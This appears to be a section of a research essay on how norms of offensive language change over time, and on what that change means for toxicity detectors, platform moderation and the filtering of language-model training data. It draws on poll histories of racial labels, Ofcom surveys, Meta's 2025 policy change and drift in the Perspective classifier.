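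A fourteenth-century letter containing "nice" isn't necessarily toxic, even though the word could then mean "foolish". In the earliest known English example, from about 1300, a woman whom Mary Magdalene has brought back to life says that she would be "nice" not to tell anyone about it. She is talking about herself and insults nobody. By about 1400, writers were also using the word to mean lascivious, scrupulous, cowardly, lazy, shy or elegant. A program that flagged every "nice" in a medieval archive would mislabel letters because it would ignore context, which is also why word lists mislabel "holy shit, you are perfect!"

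Even a clear insult from the period would be weak evidence of a change in norms. Suppose a letter from 1390 calls the recipient's brother "nice", meaning "foolish". The brother would probably resent being called a fool then or now, so the norm against it may not have changed at all. To show that a norm has changed, Berezin and colleagues need a remark that has kept its meaning but that people used to receive differently. Their current version uses "nice" only to argue that meanings and associations are unstable, and the example works well for that.

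### From "Negro" to "Black"

"Negro" is a better example of a changing norm, because it referred to the same people in 1960 as in 1990. Antony, who thinks a slur's history makes it offensive, quotes the journalist Brian Palmer on the word's decline. Palmer dates the turning point to 1966, when the activist Stokely Carmichael spoke of "black power" at a rally in Mississippi. Carmichael later argued that "Negro" implied inferiority. According to Palmer, more than two-thirds of Black Americans still preferred "Negro" in a 1968 *Newsweek* poll, but a majority preferred "black" by 1974.

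The 1968 figure looks high compared with a poll Gallup conducted for the same magazine in May 1969. Gallup asked Black Americans which terms they liked most and least.

| Term | Like most | Like least |
|---|---|---|
| Negroes | 38% | 11% |
| Colored people | 20% | 32% |
| Blacks | 19% | 26% |
| Afro-Americans | 10% | 11% |

Opinion may have moved that far in a year, but more likely the two polls asked different questions. Either way, the change was quick. In *Changing Racial Labels*, Smith counted the terms pollsters used in their questions and found that the share of questions with "Black" rose from 2.6% in the late 1960s to 84.1% in the early 1970s.

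Individuals changed more slowly than institutions. In a survey from 1979 and 1980, 64% of Black Americans born after 1942 found "Negro" and "colored" unacceptable, compared with about a third of those born before 1933. Whether "Negro" broke an accepted norm in 1980 therefore depended partly on the age of the person hearing it. The Jim Crow Museum's *When Did the Word Negro Become Socially Unacceptable?* (2010) reports that Thurgood Marshall was the last US Supreme Court justice to use "Negro" in his own words, in 1985. Marshall was the court's first Black member and had grown up when "Negro" was the respectful term. A Los Angeles Times column (2013), which calls the word outmoded but not offensive, reports that more than 36,000 people wrote it on their census forms as late as 2010.

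The norm-violation definition accounts well for words that become unacceptable over time. Printing "Negro" in a newspaper followed the accepted norm in 1955 but would violate one today. Since the word still refers to the same people, a change in what readers expect of writers could explain much of the difference in their reactions.

But people had reasons for changing the norm. "Colored" had earlier given way to "Negro" for similar reasons. Smith quotes Evan Kemp, a disability-rights advocate, who thought people would keep replacing the name of any ostracised group because contempt for the group eventually makes each name sound demeaning. If he is right, the rule against the old name is a late sign of the contempt. Critics of prohibitionism raise the same objection about slurs.

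### Surveys of offensive words

Few words have been polled in such detail, but broadcasting regulators have tracked attitudes to offensive language for decades. Ofcom, the British regulator, commissioned studies in 2005, 2010, 2016, 2021 and 2026. Ipsos' *Attitudes to potentially offensive language on TV and radio* (2016) warned that words are difficult to judge in isolation because context is important.

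The Guardian's *Viewers draw the line at racist or transphobic language* reports that over the next five years, people grew more tolerant of swearing but less tolerant of racist language. Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio revealed* (2021) found that they were especially relaxed about accidental swearing followed by a quick apology. The pattern seems to have lasted, since Ofcom's *Context and intent shape audience views on offensive language* (2026) reports that audiences find discriminatory language more problematic than swearing.

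A developer can't adapt a detector to a change like this by moving one cut-off. Raising the cut-off on a detector from 2016 would stop it from flagging some harmless swearing, but would also let through racist remarks that viewers now mind more than they used to.

Assuming that a trend will continue is equally risky. Attitudes to offensive language in New Zealand had been softening for many years, but the Broadcasting Standards Authority's *Public views on offensive language harden, racial slurs least accepted* reports that tolerance fell between 2021 and 2025, partly reversing the trend.

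These surveys measure what people accept on air, which may differ from what they accept on a forum. In March 2026, 4,289 adults assessed 183 terms for Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand*, with at least 1,000 people judging each term. They had to consider the protection of children and their own experience of offensive content. For the first time, Ofcom rated each term separately for before and after 9pm, so comparing these ratings with those from 2021 takes some care. Antoniou (2021) reports in *Ofcom publishes its research on offensive language on TV and radio* that the earlier survey covered 186 words.

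### When prejudice becomes easier to express

A norm against a kind of speech can weaken even if the meanings and ratings of words stay the same. For *Changing Norms Following the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (2018), Christian Crandall, Jason Miller and Mark White surveyed about 400 supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton shortly before and after the vote. Both camps thought it had become more acceptable to express prejudice against groups Trump had targeted in his campaign, such as Muslims and immigrants. They saw no such change for groups he hadn't targeted, such as alcoholics.

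The participants' own reported prejudice against the targeted groups fell slightly. Perhaps people compared themselves with a country that now seemed more prejudiced and concluded that they were fairly tolerant. The election could therefore have changed what people believed about others without making people more hostile themselves.

Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin (2020) tested this more directly in *From Extreme to Mainstream*. Two weeks before the same election, they asked people in strongly Republican states to authorise a donation to an anti-immigrant organisation. When the researchers promised anonymity, 54% agreed. When participants thought someone might learn of their choice, only 34% did. The researchers had told another randomly chosen group that Trump was certain to win their state, and in that group the gap between private and public choices disappeared.

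Bicchieri's account of norms predicts this result. Many people were already willing to support the organisation but held back because they expected disapproval. News about their neighbours removed that expectation. In a second experiment, people also punished someone less for expressing a xenophobic view in a place where the view was popular.

Under the norm-violation definition, an anti-immigrant remark in such a state could have become less toxic by local readers' standards within weeks. As with desensitisation, the lower score wouldn't mean immigrants had less to fear. They may have had more to fear, because people who had kept quiet were now ready to speak.

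### Meta's new rules

A company can change its written rules much faster than its users change their norms. On 7 January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, loosened its policy on hate speech and renamed it "hateful conduct". The new policy lets users call people mentally ill because they are gay or transgender. Meta also stopped using automated systems to look for less serious violations and now waits for users to report them.

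Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, gave the reasons in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025). He argued that people should be able to post what they can say on television or in Congress. He also estimated that one or two of every ten removals in the previous month might have been mistakes. In his first argument, he is claiming that Meta's rules had become stricter than the norms of American public life. That may be true of what politicians say about immigration, but a remark common in Congress can still violate the norms of many people who read it on Facebook.

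GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, objected that Meta was inviting attacks on LGBTQ people, women and immigrants. In April 2025, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, criticised the company for acting hastily and publishing no assessment of the effects on human rights.

Meta reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States in the first quarter of 2025 as in the previous quarter. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. The company removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct, the fewest in a quarter since 2018. The number of removals can't show whether there was less hate, because a post that the rules now allow no longer counts as a violation, even if it upsets many people.

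A survey of users avoids this problem. GLAAD and two other campaign groups surveyed about 7,000 people in 86 countries, and 77% said they felt less safe expressing themselves on Meta's platforms after the change. But campaigners recruited the respondents, so people already worried about the new rules were probably more likely to take part.

The episode matters for the CSF because Berezin and colleagues suggest platform rules as one standard for judging whether a message violates a norm. By Meta's rules, a post calling gay people mentally ill would have been a violation on 6 January but not on 8 January. A gay reader's view of the post presumably didn't change between those dates. Platform rules can show which posts a company will remove, but researchers also need to ask readers which norms they think a post breaks.

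### What change does to detectors

Detectors also change, sometimes without anyone knowing. RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of text openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers rescored it with a later version of Perspective, the Google-built classifier that closes this month. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the order of 37 language models in a widely used toxicity ranking.

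The prompts were the same as before, but Jigsaw had retrained the classifier. It had good reason to, because slurs and coded insults keep changing. However, it published no record of the changes and gave researchers no way to keep using an old version, so they couldn't tell whether the new scores reflected new norms, a better reading of the old norms, or new errors. A company whose model moved up the ranking might have mistaken a change in the classifier for an improvement in its model.

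A forum can appear to get more toxic when it has improved by current standards, because raters' standards change. Suppose raters in 2020 found 10% of a forum's comments toxic, and raters in 2026 find 12% of its new comments toxic. If the 2026 raters also judge the 2020 comments and find 16% of them toxic, the forum has improved by their standard. Under the norm-violation definition, 10% and 16% can both be correct for the 2020 comments, each by the norms of the people who rated them. To find out whether people are behaving differently, researchers need to have the same raters judge old and new comments together.

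They could also keep an old classifier and run it on new comments to approximate how people in 2020 would have judged them. This works only while the language stays familiar. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Mali Jin and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on older data did significantly worse on later data. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on hate speech that evolves over time and found that the models' results didn't match their scores on fixed benchmarks. A model that performs well on a benchmark several years old may therefore misjudge current insults.

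Both studies combine changes that need different fixes. If users invent a new slur, developers can train a detector on its meaning. But when readers come to see an old joke as degrading, a detector that interprets the joke correctly may still give it the wrong score, and only new ratings will correct this. With an LLM judge, developers can write the new standard into the prompt and record the date, so that later researchers know which year's norms it reflects.

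Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. After Perspective closes, researchers will still be able to study how it scored those texts, but nobody will be able to use it to score comments written in 2027.

### How taking offence changes the rules

People can also change norms by reacting to speech, as McTernan explains in the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Taking Offense with Emily McTernan*. She sees offence as a defence of one's social standing. If someone in a meeting jokes about disabled people and a colleague raises an eyebrow or stays pointedly silent, everyone present learns that the colleague objects. If nobody defends the joke, they also learn that the norm may be shifting. In Bicchieri's terms, the silence changes their beliefs about what others think people ought to do.

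McTernan thinks people have to show offence more dramatically online, especially on Twitter, because strangers there can't see a raised eyebrow. The same joke may get an awkward pause in an office and a furious reply online, even if people mind it equally. This is another reason not to judge how severe a violation is by how harsh the replies are.

McTernan worries that platforms interrupt this process when they delete too much. A public objection such as "we don't say that now" can teach hundreds of later readers about a norm, but only if they can see the remark that prompted it. A platform may also delete the objection itself. Facebook temporarily banned a user for writing "all men are scum" in a post about the MeToo movement, a remark McTernan considers part of the argument about how men should treat women. She accepts that platforms should remove some extremely harmful content, but is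 concerned about what they lose by removing everything that offends.

The philosopher Robert Mark Simpson is more worried that people will take offence too readily. In *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (2018), he distinguishes *raw* offence, an immediate feeling of aversion, from *processed* offence, which lasts because a person has decided that the act was intolerable. In one of his examples, Ann unexpectedly sees a man's genitals in public. Her first reaction is much the same whether he is a flasher or an athlete whose shorts have torn, but her feelings an hour later depend on which she thinks he is.

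Simpson then argues as follows:

1. Raw offence turns into processed offence when people interpret what happened as intolerable.
2. Social meanings guide their interpretation.
3. The law helps to create social meanings, so a law against offensive conduct tells people that their feelings of offence deserve attention.
4. Such a law will therefore tend to make people take offence more often.

Simpson calls this the "Backfiring Problem", because the law would produce more of what it was supposed to prevent. One objection is that laws against noise don't seem to make people more sensitive to noise. He replies that a horrible noise bothers people in much the same way everywhere, while what offends them varies much more with culture. This is plausible, but he offers no data and acknowledges that his claims depend partly on facts nobody has established.

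David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found some evidence for a similar effect in an experiment that didn't involve a law. They asked people to reject unethical research proposals. As the researchers made clearly unethical proposals rarer, participants began to reject ambiguous ones that they would have accepted earlier. This resembles Durkheim's society of saints, where small faults cause a scandal. The result suggests that a detector could become stricter each time moderators remove the worst comments from a forum and developers retrain the detector on members' new ratings.

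The CSF could also set off Simpson's mechanism. If a forum announces that it removes comments when members report stress, it encourages members to dwell on comments they might have forgotten. Their stress ratings then rise, and the forum removes more comments. A platform that blocks a comment before anyone reads it may have the opposite effect, since nobody has been offended in the first place.

McTernan and Simpson can both be right about what happens, and they disagree mainly about whether to welcome it. When women stop putting up with constant interruptions, more people take offence and the norm improves. McTernan also describes a professor who overestimates the deference he deserves, and whose offence at every slight does no good. Ratings of violation and stress go up in both cases.

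### The reformer's problem

People who improve a norm often have to break the old one first. The history of the word "Black" is a good example, because the reformers were trying to change how members of their own group spoke. When Carmichael urged people to give up "Negro", many Black Americans still disliked the alternative. Smith reports that in 1963, Black and White college students both rated "black person" less favourably than "Negro".

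In a 1969 Gallup poll, 26% of Black respondents named "Blacks" as the term they liked least, and only 11% named "Negroes". A detector trained on those answers would have penalised "Blacks", the word reformers preferred, more than "Negroes", the word they wanted to replace, and five years later it would have been wrong. Choosing the people being discussed as the audience helps with a racist forum, but it doesn't solve the reformer's problem, because those people may also object to a change they later welcome.

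Moderation could also make the detector's judgement self-fulfilling. If platforms in 1969 had hidden posts that used "Blacks", fewer people would have got used to the word, and the next poll might have shown that people still disliked it, giving the developer evidence that the detector was right.

Berezin and colleagues recommend particular care with activism, but moderators can't recognise a reformer in advance, because people who want worse norms also break the existing ones. The politicians and donors who made it easier to express contempt for immigrants, for example, were also challenging a rule they thought wrong. Whether a campaign eventually succeeds doesn't show whether its norm was better, since bad norms can become accepted too. A moderator has to judge whether people would be treated better under the new norm, and neither rating in the CSF measures that.

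Researchers can at least find out when a norm is in dispute. The gap between older and younger Black Americans in the 1979–1980 survey was a sign that the rule about "Negro" was still changing. If a detector's raters divide by age in the same way, averaging their scores hides the dispute. A moderator who knows about the dispute could leave a post up while people argue over the norm, unless the post does serious harm.

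### Which period's norms should judge old texts?

In May 1948, Gallup asked Americans whether "white and colored men" should serve together throughout the armed services. Pew Research Center's *Racial Labeling in Survey Questions* (2010) reproduces the question, which was polite by the standards of the time. Martin Luther King used "Negro" 15 times in his 1963 "I Have a Dream" speech. A detector that applied today's norms to the words alone might flag both the question and the speech.

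The 2023 definition seems to favour the norms of the writer's own time, since Berezin and colleagues wanted to judge fourteenth-century letters by what "nice" meant then. Their proposal to train a model on writing from one period, such as seventeenth-century British literature, might work well for the meanings of words. It would work less well for norms, because the model would learn mostly from people who could write and get published. Their writing would seldom include a servant's opinion of how masters spoke to servants.

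The narrator of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), a white boy in Missouri before the Civil War, constantly uses the most notorious slur for Black people. Antony suggests that if Twain reproduced the local dialect accurately, a boy like Huck would have learned the word as the common name for Black people. His use of it broke none of his white neighbours' norms. But the habits of white speakers don't show how the enslaved people who also lived in Missouri heard the word.

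Under the CSF, the same text can have different scores for different audiences. The Gallup question can score zero for people who answered it in 1948 and higher for a student who reads it now. But the score for the 1948 audience can only be a guess, because nobody measured their stress.

The right audience depends on what someone wants to know. A historian who asks whether newspapers became more hostile to immigrants between 1900 and 1950 should use the norms of each period, or the results will partly measure changes in vocabulary. A teacher choosing a novel for a class needs to know how today's pupils will react. Ofcom's 2021 study found mixed views about old programmes that might offend, but many people wanted broadcasters to show a warning, which lets today's viewers know what to expect and leaves the programme uncut.

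Developers who filter old text out of a language model's training data have a harder choice between today's norms and those of the period. A filter based on today's norms would remove some hateful writing that a filter based on period norms would keep. But it might also remove King's speech and the 1948 poll, so the model would learn less about how Americans argued over segregation.
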